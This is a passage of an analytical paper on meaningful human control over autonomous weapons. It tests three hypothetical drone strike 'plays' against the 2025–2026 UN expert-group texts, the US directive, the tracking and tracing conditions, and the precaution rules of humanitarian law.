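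That doesn't make Play B unlawful. The December draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" and lists measures by which states should ensure it. One is to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The last limit would make no sense if a person had to approve every engagement. The draft therefore accepts advance approval within limits, but Play B lacks one of those limits, a maximum number of strikes. Adding "no more than six" to the play would be easy and would help if an operator expected two launchers and there were twenty.

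The draft also prohibits states from using these weapons, however thorough the paperwork, if the weapons' effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. An approver who doesn't know whether Play B's box holds a clinic will have difficulty meeting that standard.

#### The last week of talks

On September 4, 2026, the day the group finished its work in Geneva, the chair stated for the record how the group understood its definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A category or class within which the system decides what to strike does not count. This distinction is nearly the same as the one in the US directive, and it separates Play A from Play B. The requirement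 that personnel have "themselves determined" the targets may be stricter than the directive when a program proposes six launchers and the operator accepts the list with one click.

The chair's reading also differs from the directive on how to classify a weapon. The directive goes by what the weapon's makers intend, while the chair said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". Under the chair's reading, drones that can run Play B might count as autonomous weapons even on a day when their operator runs only Play A. This is hard to reconcile with the exception for specific groups, which a government would rely on to exempt Play A, because that exception depends on what people do in a particular attack.

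In the same hours, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that they also had language on predictability, reliability and ethics deleted, in a closed session to which each brought about ten lawyers.

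A duty to review each target before the strike would have ruled out Play B as defined, but the deleted clause may have been less strict than the press summary suggested. The December draft called only for a human to assess legal obligations "with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". A commander and a legal adviser could do that over a map before launch. If the clause came from that passage, it could have allowed Play B.

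The adopted report still requires human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach the word "human" to both nouns, but the chair spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the result, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government could use that wording to argue that software supplies the control by enforcing the edge of the box, and that a person exercised the judgment earlier by drawing it.

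### What states decided in November

The report is non-binding, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* notes, so its future depended on the convention's review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not get one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft mandate still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

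The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. Until then, an officer who approves a play has no new international rule to follow beyond the existing law of war.

The UN General Assembly, where no state can block a vote, has gone further on procedure but not on substance. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that discussion of these weapons expanded from Geneva to New York during 2025. That December the Assembly urged states to complete the Geneva text with a view to negotiations, in a resolution that the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution doesn't settle whether a person must approve each strike.

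### Judgment or control

The United States has long avoided the word "control", and it explained why in an August 2018 working paper for the expert group. It argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. It also argued that automation can help a commander's decision take effect as intended. Its aim was for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and it held that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation.

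This is close to Roff and Moyes's complaint about the "fire" button, which they call a failure of control. The two sides agree that a reflexive click is worthless but disagree about what has to happen after a thoughtful one. Judgment is a mental act that a commander can complete before the drones take off, while control suggests a hold on events that continues while they fly. A government that plans to use plays therefore has a practical reason to prefer "judgment", whatever the merits of the 2018 argument. Boulanin and colleagues think both terms express the same concern and that the real disagreement is about how and when people must exercise control.

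Washington's reason for wanting the September deletions is harder to explain, since its own directive contains similar provisions, as 凤凰网 points out. The most likely reason is that the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but not an international text. Both the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia told the conference's preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. Under that approach, a state could declare that approving Play C is its chosen form of control.

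Turkey made the clearest case for approval in advance. On the last day of the talks, it stated for the record that the text does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Turkey's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are less contentious than choosing whom to strike, but its wording is general enough to cover Play B.

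Support for approving each attack is more diffuse. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control and regrets the late deletions, but that position does not require a person to consent to every shot. The deleted clause on reviewing targets came closest to such a demand. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Canada, France and South Korea said the day before the deletions that they could accept the chair's draft as it stood. The clause was presumably in that draft, so they could at least tolerate it. Most of the 98 states in favor of a treaty want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but that does not make them all opponents of plays.

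### The three plays under each document

The table sets out what each document would ask of a play. The US directive is included for comparison.

| | Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | US directive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | User understands the outcome sought | Limit the type of target | Limit types and number of engagements; military objects only | Type allowed after senior review |
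| Time | Start while information is still relevant | Limit the duration | Limit the duration | Match the commander's intentions |
| Place | User understands the context | Limit the area; keep civilians away where possible | Defined perimeter | Match the commander's intentions |
| Supervision | Potential for timely intervention | User can supervise and intervene where necessary | No duty to watch; system can't significantly change its mission alone | Not required of every autonomous weapon |
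| Abort | By a person or another system | Deactivation and fail-safes | Timely deactivation, or the weapon disables itself | Stop or ask if it can't keep within limits |

Play A meets the requirements in every column, provided the drones keep track of the six launchers. The operator knows the targets, has information that is minutes old, and can stop the attack. Play A also meets the Red Cross's two extra rules.

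Whether Play B satisfies the documents depends on what the operator knows about the box. With fresh reconnaissance, a cap on strikes and someone watching, it satisfies all four, though not Article 36's slogan if each launcher counts as a separate attack. Without these conditions, it can still comply with the directive if it has passed the senior review. But it falls short of Roff and Moyes's requirement of accurate information about the context, and probably of the "reasonable certainty" in the SIPRI report.

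Play C fits the December draft surprisingly well. It has a time limit, a perimeter and one type of target, and a person wrote the trigger, so the system changes nothing in its mission when the radar comes on. The draft lets states choose between timely deactivation and a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself, so a timer that ends the order after 48 hours might count as the abort, even if nobody is awake. The obstacle is the draft's prohibition on effects that the user can't anticipate and limit, and whether Play C violates it depends on where it is used. A commander could foresee the play's effects two days ahead in a fenced, uninhabited test range, but not in a valley where families are fleeing the fighting. The December text would prohibit using the play in the valley, even with the same settings.

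## The tracking and tracing conditions applied to an approved play

None of the international documents settles what makes human control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two necessary conditions that engineers could design for, which they called tracking and tracing. Neither condition includes a click or a time limit, so a play that a person authorized hours before the first strike could in principle meet both.

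### Guidance control

The conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. To explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have causes, they argued that responsibility requires "guidance control" over an action, which has two parts.

The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of cases it would detect a strong reason to act differently and change the outcome. This condition is not met when an agoraphobic man knows he should step outside to help someone but cannot make himself do it.

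The process must also be the person's own. People own a decision process when they see that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they knowingly adopted a random process.

The coin toss is the closest of these cases to a play, because the person hands the decision to something outside their own head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory in this direction by treating the weapon, its software and its operators as parts of one process through which commanders act, and applying both requirements to the whole.

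### What each condition requires

Tracking corresponds to responding to reasons. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if the belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of children at a target:

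- If children were present, the system would report children.
- If no children were present, it would not report any.

Similarly, the system must be one that would behave differently if the people behind it had different moral reasons. A good record in trials doesn't prove that it would. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by looking for snow in the background. A program for Play B that had learned to recognize camouflage netting instead of launchers could do just as well in trials, and then attack a bread truck under a net.

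Tracing corresponds to ownership. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold its behavior against them. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because the crash traces back to the decision to drink.

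### Why nobody has to act at the moment of force

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. But Roorda holds that control is sufficient if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda about timing, and hold that a person can be in control without being close to the effect in time or space. An approver at a map table could therefore satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions.

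Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Roorda that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does. In 2018 they concluded that robots that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, because the robots could not respond to the reasoning that the law of war requires. That conclusion was about the machines of the time, so each new weapon needs its own assessment.

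Tracking depends on the environment as well as the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control if planners give it a lane separate from theirs. The equivalent for a play is the choice of box. Even with crude software, Play C might satisfy tracking on an empty test range, because the reasons its drones cannot respond to never arise there.

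### Does the play respond to the clinic?

Suppose that after approval one of the launchers parks beside a clinic. The approver now has a strong reason to hold fire, and tracking requires that this reason affect what happens. The drones would have to hold fire or ask if the launcher were beside the clinic, but go ahead with the attack if it were not.

Because the system includes its operators, the play can pass this test if the drones can detect the clinic themselves or if an operator can see it and abort. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the conditions to people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, also treats control as a property of the whole arrangement, from design and training to later review.

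Play A can also fail the tracking condition. By marking six launchers, the operator settles which vehicles the drones may strike, but not what may be next to them. If the drones ignore their surroundings and nobody is watching, they will strike a launcher beside a clinic, just as they would under Play B. Play A's advantage is that the operator looked at each launcher shortly before, so fewer changes are likely to have gone unexamined. A Play B that reliably held fire near medical buildings would track the reason to spare the clinic better than a Play A without such a rule. How well a play meets the tracking condition therefore doesn't follow from its class under the US directive, which depends on who selected the targets.

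The refugee camp in Play C is the same kind of reason, and it also has no effect unless a rule covers it or someone is awake to intervene.

#### Whose reasons count

A play involves at least three people whose reasons might matter: the approver, the play's author, and the higher commander who wanted the launchers destroyed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify only that the reasons must be human. In their view, a system can be under control without always tracking the operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks those of someone else in the chain. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* infers from this that an engineer or a policymaker may count as partly in control. An author who wrote "hold fire within 200 meters of a marked medical site" into Play B would thus share control over strikes years later.

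The three people's reasons can diverge. Suppose the higher commander wanted the launchers destroyed so that transport aircraft could cross the valley, and then cancels the flight while the play is running. The drones continue to strike, following the approver's instructions and the author's rules, even though the commander's purpose for the attack no longer exists. To track that purpose, the play would need a link to the commander's decision, such as a condition that the attack continues only while the flight is still planned.

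Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later supplied terms for this problem. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, they distinguish near ("proximal") reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from distant ("distal") ones, such as plans, norms and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to slow down, merge or yield and still not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* orders these reasons from most distant to nearest as values, norms, plans and intentions.

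This distinction helps the case for approving plays. People can state their plans, norms and values beforehand, whereas the reasons for striking this launcher at this minute appear only while the play is running. Baum and colleagues build a theory of advance oversight on this point. The person in charge writes an agenda with four kinds of content, and for Play B it might look like this:

- purposes: keep the air corridor open until 16:00;
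- boundaries: one box, one type of launcher, no more than six strikes;
- considerations for hard cases: patients in a clinic matter more than one launcher;
- triggers for asking a person: people within 100 meters, or a link lost for more than a minute.

Baum and colleagues' own example is an AI assistant that handles a professor's email. The professor reviews what the assistant did, notices that it has been declining too many students, and corrects the agenda. With a strike play, the error that reveals a gap in the instructions may be the destruction of the clinic, so the play's author would have to find such gaps in simulation, which Baum and colleagues recommend only as an aid to drafting.

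#### An ambiguity in "reasons"

According to Baum and colleagues, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp found that the tracking condition does not specify whether it refers to motivating or normative reasons. Motivating reasons are the considerations a person believes they are acting on. Normative reasons count for or against an action whether or not anyone cares about them.

Suppose the approver of Play B knows about the clinic and is indifferent to it. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, a strike that destroys the clinic satisfies the condition. If it concerns normative reasons, the strike does not satisfy it, because the patients are a reason against the strike whether or not the approver cares about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to rely on motivating reasons in their example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the law of war. They hold that she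 satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions and that the attack is unlawful, deliberate and attributable to her, so on their view a person can have meaningful control and still do wrong.

Veluwenkamp argues that only normative reasons give the kind of control the framework is meant to secure. But if the clinic is a reason for everyone to hold fire, a play that responds to it isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking can't help establish who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons attach to people through their roles. On this view, protecting the clinic would be the approver's reason because the approver is the officer authorizing force there. This reply works best when one person is in charge, but most plays would have an author, an approver and a commander, and Baum and colleagues leave out deployments in which several people share oversight.

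Even if everyone agrees on which reasons count, those reasons, once weighed, may not favor a single option. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the framework has neglected such cases. If the launcher beside the clinic were about to fire on a town, two conscientious commanders might decide differently without either making a mistake. A play that handles this case on its own applies a choice its author made, perhaps without realizing it was a choice. The approver should at least be able to see that choice, and a cautious author would have the drones refer such cases to a person.

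### What the approver has to understand

For Play A, the approver needs to know how reliably the drones track the six marked vehicles and what they do when they lose track of one. Which drone attacks which launcher matters only if it changes the danger to people nearby.

Play B requires much more of the approver, who has to know what the software mistakes for a launcher, whether it detects people and buildings, what the drones do if the radio link fails, and how many strikes they could make. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a similar list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor. According to Saxon, a general must consider whether the weapon can comply with the law in this battlespace, whether the mission calls for closer supervision, whether staff could shut the weapon off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio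 and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because official procedures require it.

Kozlovski observes that the framework is deliberately vague about whether the person must understand a system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves. For plays, a sensible middle position is that the approver should be able to predict which changes in the box would stop the drones. The approver of Play B needs to know whether a clinic would stop them, and expertise in neural networks is neither required nor a substitute for that knowledge.

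#### Whether several people can share the understanding

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require any one person to understand a whole weapon system, since nobody does. A pilot relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, but must still check beforehand that the aircraft will allow him or her to do what is right. Designers, in turn, have a duty to make that check feasible. For plays, this means that whoever writes the play must give the approver a description that a busy officer can read and test.

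But an organization can divide the understanding among its members only so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will take care of them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. It would also fail for Play B if the engineers knew that the play mistakes crane trucks for launchers in the rain but the approver did not. Telling the approver would satisfy the tracing condition without any change to the software.

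The tracing condition can be met even if the approver is asleep when the play runs. Suppose the officer who approved Play C on Monday understood that families might flee into the valley by Tuesday night, and accepted the risk. The deaths then trace to that officer, just as a crash traces to the driver's drinking, though whether a court could convict the officer is a separate question. Play C may therefore satisfy tracing but fail tracking, because the drones act the same way whether or not the families arrive. Since both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, the play is not under such control in that valley, even though there is an obvious person to blame.

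### Four properties for designers

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four more concrete properties and illustrates them with self-driving cars and automated hiring. The table applies these properties to the three plays.

| Property | Play A | Play B | Play C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit domain of situations in which the system both can and ought to operate | Six vehicles, plus a rule about what may be near them | Box, type and time, plus conditions such as "no clinic" | Has to cover whatever may happen in 48 hours |
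| People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | Screen and drones refer to the same six vehicles | Operator learns of a launcher only when a drone finds it | Approver's picture may be two days old |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | Operator can watch six known vehicles | Authority covers 100 square kilometers, ability only what reconnaissance shows | Nobody can act if nobody is awake |
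| Clear links between machine actions and people aware of their responsibility | Strike leads back to a launcher somebody marked | Strike leads back to a description and a software match | Strike leads back to an order, a trigger and a match |

The third property in the table comes with a rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. The approver of Play B breaks this rule by authorizing strikes across a box that they can see only in part. Better reconnaissance or a smaller box would help bring ability in line with authority, but formal sign-off does not. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has final authority over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations, and so lacks the ability to exercise that authority.

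This property is also stricter than the 2018 account. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the relevant people to be able to influence the system throughout its operation, which brings back a form of supervision that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not require. They also concede that their explicit links may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and a system with all four may still not be. If they are right, Play C is not under meaningful human control whenever nobody can intervene, even if it would have responded correctly to everything in the valley.

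### Three roles for the human

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, approach control by listing what the human is there to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, assign the person three roles:

- As "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive damage.
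- As "accountability attractor", the person meets the conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law.
- As "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, decides about people's lives, bodies and property.

They reject the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders exercise sufficient control while planning an attack. They object that relying on planning alone leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, when the conditions that justified its use may change quickly. This directly challenges the idea that approving a play is enough to preserve human judgment.

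As an alternative, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* adapts five levels of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At L1, a human selects the targets and starts the attack. At L2, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At L3, a program selects the targets and a human must approve them before the attack. At L4, the program attacks unless a human vetoes it. At L5, it attacks on the basis of goals set during planning, with no further human involvement. L1 and L2 would be the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control, although the later article allows that a box might suffice if its space and time are so tightly limited that the targeting decisions reliably trace to the operator.

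Play A does well under this scheme. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves, and they attribute the targeting to the human who launched it. For targets planned in advance, however, they would have an operator confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Much can change in 40 minutes, so Play A would probably need that confirmation shortly before the strikes.

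For Play B, the nearest case is the British Brimstone missile in the mode that lets it search for targets in a "kill box". Its operator must be convinced that there are targets in the box, since the missile cannot loiter. Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a "missing link", because the weapon rather than the person selects the target, and they call it a borderline case. Play B's drones can wait and search, so the play goes beyond a borderline case. Play C resembles the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for radars for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize it because the enemy may move a radar next to a school in that time.

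The philosopher Susanne Burri has defended advance decisions of this kind. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, she argues that a conscientious commander will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can recognize conditions sufficient to make a strike permissible, and that a commander who uses them elsewhere is responsible for the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one he or she imagined, and that this confidence declines as the scene becomes more cluttered and changeable. The two positions are partly compatible, since a commander could have that confidence about an empty desert for 40 minutes.

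The main disagreement is over whether a moral agent must make the decision to kill. Better sensors can help a person act as a fail-safe, and good records can help establish accountability, but no technical improvement turns software into a moral agent. Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a robot that kills by its algorithms, just as he sees nothing inconsiderate in a lion that hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a decision to take a life involves more than verifying that the target is legitimate. Anyone who accepts their argument must reject Play B when the launcher has people in it, however accurate the drones become, but can still accept Play A, in which a person chose every launcher. Under the 2018 account, Play B could become acceptable if the drones responded to moral reasons well enough and the approver understood the drones.

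### Measuring the conditions

Critics object that nobody can tell how much tracking or tracing is enough. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave it to a qualitative study of each situation to determine how much is enough. An officer who has to approve or refuse Play B needs a more definite answer.

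Methods for measuring meaningful human control are further along for cars than for weapons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a method he and his colleagues developed for automated driving that assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score for tracing. For weapons, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) found no scored test with thresholds that could be compared with a legal standard, and aims to supply one. The proposed test considers, among other things, whether people can understand, predict, audit and override the system and whether they have time to do so. It gives override the most weight.

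That weighting disfavors advance approval, because a play that nobody can abort would lose the most heavily weighted points even if its approver had foreseen everything. The scheme also counts understanding toward tracking, whereas the 2018 account places the person's understanding under tracing. A single total could therefore hide whether the drones failed to respond or the approver failed to understand, and these faults need different remedies.

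Some parts of tracking are easier to measure than the objection implies. Testers can run Play B in simulation with and without a clinic beside the launcher and count how often the drones hold fire in each case. These tests cover only the reasons that someone thought to include. A high score for clinics is little evidence of how the drones would respond to a school bus, a surrendering crew or a canceled flight.

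### Meeting the conditions on paper

The more serious objection is that an organization can produce the documents without having control. Baum and colleagues call this an illusion of control and admit that their own scheme is vulnerable to it, because agendas and inspection records look the same whether or not anybody thought about them. The wording of the tracing condition adds to the problem, since it only requires a person to be "in the position to understand". An approver who received a clear description of Play B but never opened it was in that position.

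Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial reply. As they define it, tracing helps to find someone to blame afterward, but it also calls for people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. They say control may be missing if commanders don't feel that the system's actions are theirs. An approver who never opened the play's description fails by that standard. But an investigator can check a training certificate far more easily than a sense of ownership, and the certificate is weak evidence because people tend to trust machines too readily. Baum and colleagues add that the person in charge still owes an explanation to those harmed, whether or not the paperwork is in order. This gives approvers a motive to read what they approve, though the duty to explain arises only after someone has been hurt.

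### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue from a military perspective that human control is too demanding a requirement. They take it to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which slows the machines down and fails when the enemy jams the radio link. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states an intent and the machines act on their own within it, as subordinate officers do.

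The objection is a good one against anyone who requires continuous supervision, and it applies to some extent to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. It does not apply to the 2018 account, which never required supervision. A commander's intent is a distant reason, and the machines would have to track it. Hepworth and colleagues give reason to doubt that they could, since their own comparison of command principles rates machines "Yes and No" on understanding and on commander's intent, and "No" on mutual trust. A play with a firm box and a list of prohibitions is less flexible than an order that states only an intent, but testers can much more easily establish whether the drones will follow the play.

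Hepworth and colleagues also mention a 2023 proposal by Devitt that is closer to a play. She suggested "advanced control directives", which set out well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may take in a range of scenarios. She modeled them on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. Patients who write one try to imagine the situations in which doctors will read it, and the approver of Play C has to imagine the situations that could arise in a valley two nights later.

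## When authority is given, how specific it is and whether it can be withdrawn

Targeting law places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, but it contains no test of human control. Those people cannot fulfil all of their duties before the attack starts. Armed forces have nevertheless authorized force in advance for decades, sometimes without knowing exactly what they would hit. Whether that practice supports the use of plays depends on when people give the authority, how specific they make it and whether they can withdraw it.

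### The duty of precaution

The main rule is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. Its opening paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) takes these operations to include troop movements and maneuvers as well as attacks. The people running Play B therefore owe this care while the drones are still searching, before any attack.

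Under Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the target, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and hold back if they can expect excessive harm. The first two duties require everything "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

The choice of methods includes details that a play usually leaves to software, such as the direction of attack. Quéguiner cites the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. In Play A, the operator picks the six launchers, but the software picks the direction of attack. If one launcher stands in front of an apartment block, choosing the direction is a precaution, and the operator has to set it beforehand or know that the software will choose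 it sensibly.

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it proves unlawful. It does not specify who must do this, but Quéguiner argues that the duty binds everyone down to the crew who release the weapon. His examples come from NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. On April 14, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had been bombing was military. They stopped the bombing for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the operation when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In another case, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered it into the woods.

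In both cases a person received new information and could act on it. If nobody watches Play C, the refugee camp never "becomes apparent" to anyone, and a lawyer could argue that the duty to cancel never arises. Quéguiner's reading makes that argument weak. He holds that instructions issued before an attack can never be final, and that an attacker who lets time pass between deciding and attacking must update the information about the target.

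The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the same view of advance instructions and adds that designers should enable users to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. In the ICRC's view, an attacker cannot use the nature of a weapon to excuse omitting a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. So a commander who could have used Play B with a person watching needs a good reason to use Play C unwatched.

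Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that a person does not have to make these judgments, because Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it. He adds that software may one day do the analysis as well as people or better, and that states have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets. The ICRC takes "those who plan or decide" to mean human beings, which is the more natural reading of a text from 1977. Even if Jensen is right, his argument supports only plays whose software performs the analysis. Play B's software compares vehicles with a description, but it does not estimate how many patients are in the clinic or weigh the harm to them against the value of destroying a launcher.

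### The American position

The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, so Article 57 does not bind them as treaty law. At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces, in a personal capacity, noted wide agreement that customary law requires some precautions, but disagreement about their exact scope and wording. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a survey of official American statements in a 2011 yearbook, found no single authoritative list of the provisions that the United States accepts as customary law.

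American officers work from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. According to the Department of Defense, the July 2023 update describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets. The Debrief reported that the manual still allows commanders to act decisively when time is short, based on a good-faith assessment of what they know at the time.

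For a play, it is unclear whether the time of approval or the time of the strike counts. When the operator approves Play B, nobody has seen any particular launcher or has information about one. Only the software's match could overcome the presumption for a given vehicle, and the match comes later and may never be shown to a human. If the time of approval counts, an investigator would judge the approver of Play C on Monday's reconnaissance. If the time of the strike counts, the investigator would have to ask what anyone knew on Tuesday night, when the approver was asleep.

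### One attack or many

The moment that matters for human judgment depends partly on what counts as an attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, including in defense. This definition doesn't settle whether a weapon that strikes several times makes one attack or several, or whether an attack starts at launch or when the weapon selects a target.

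The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but considers all of these attacks to begin at activation, after which the system needs no further human intervention. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before that point. It also cites the treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that normally apply to an attack take effect when someone lays the mine.

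The ICRC's definition settles when Play C begins, which the US directive leaves open. Nobody has to intervene after the commander approves the standing order, so under that definition every strike begins with the approval, up to 48 hours before the last explosion. When approving the order, the commander must therefore be satisfied that any strike that could happen, anywhere in the box and at any time, would be lawful, allowing for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. An approver who doesn't know what besides a launcher might trigger a strike fails this test. The ICRC calls activating a weapon without that knowledge an indiscriminate attack, and that would cover an operator who approves Play B without knowing whether the software mistakes crane trucks for launchers.

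The rival view is that an attacker may judge a coordinated operation as a whole. According to the ICRC, ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have taken this position on military advantage. The US manual takes it too. Quéguiner's example is an army that destroys every bridge over a river to stop an enemy advance. Destroying one bridge achieves almost nothing, so each strike may look disproportionate unless the attacker counts their combined result.

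Suppose Play B is meant to open an air corridor, which requires destroying all six launchers in the box. Five stand in empty fields, but a strike on the sixth would probably kill ten patients in a clinic. Those deaths are easier to justify when weighed against opening the corridor than against destroying one launcher. The ICRC accepts weighing the strikes together if they serve a single objective, such as defeating an air-defense system, and the operation is a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise it wants the attacker to weigh each strike separately. Play B may qualify, but Play C probably doesn't, because it strikes launchers whenever a radar comes on during a two-day period, and nobody has tied those strikes to a single result.

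Judging the operation as a whole does not remove the duty to cancel an attack. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver about to fire on one of the bridges who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians under it. The driver must at least pause to let them leave, or ask for confirmation, whatever the planners decided. Anyone who defends a play by judging the operation as a whole has to explain who or what would make that check in place of the driver.

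### Force that commanders already authorize in advance

In US joint doctrine, a kill box is a three-dimensional area in which aircraft can attack ground targets without clearing each attack with the headquarters that established it. It resembles Play B's engagement area, but it removes only the need for that coordination. Pilots must still identify each target and follow the rules of engagement, so people keep the judgment that Play B assigns to software.

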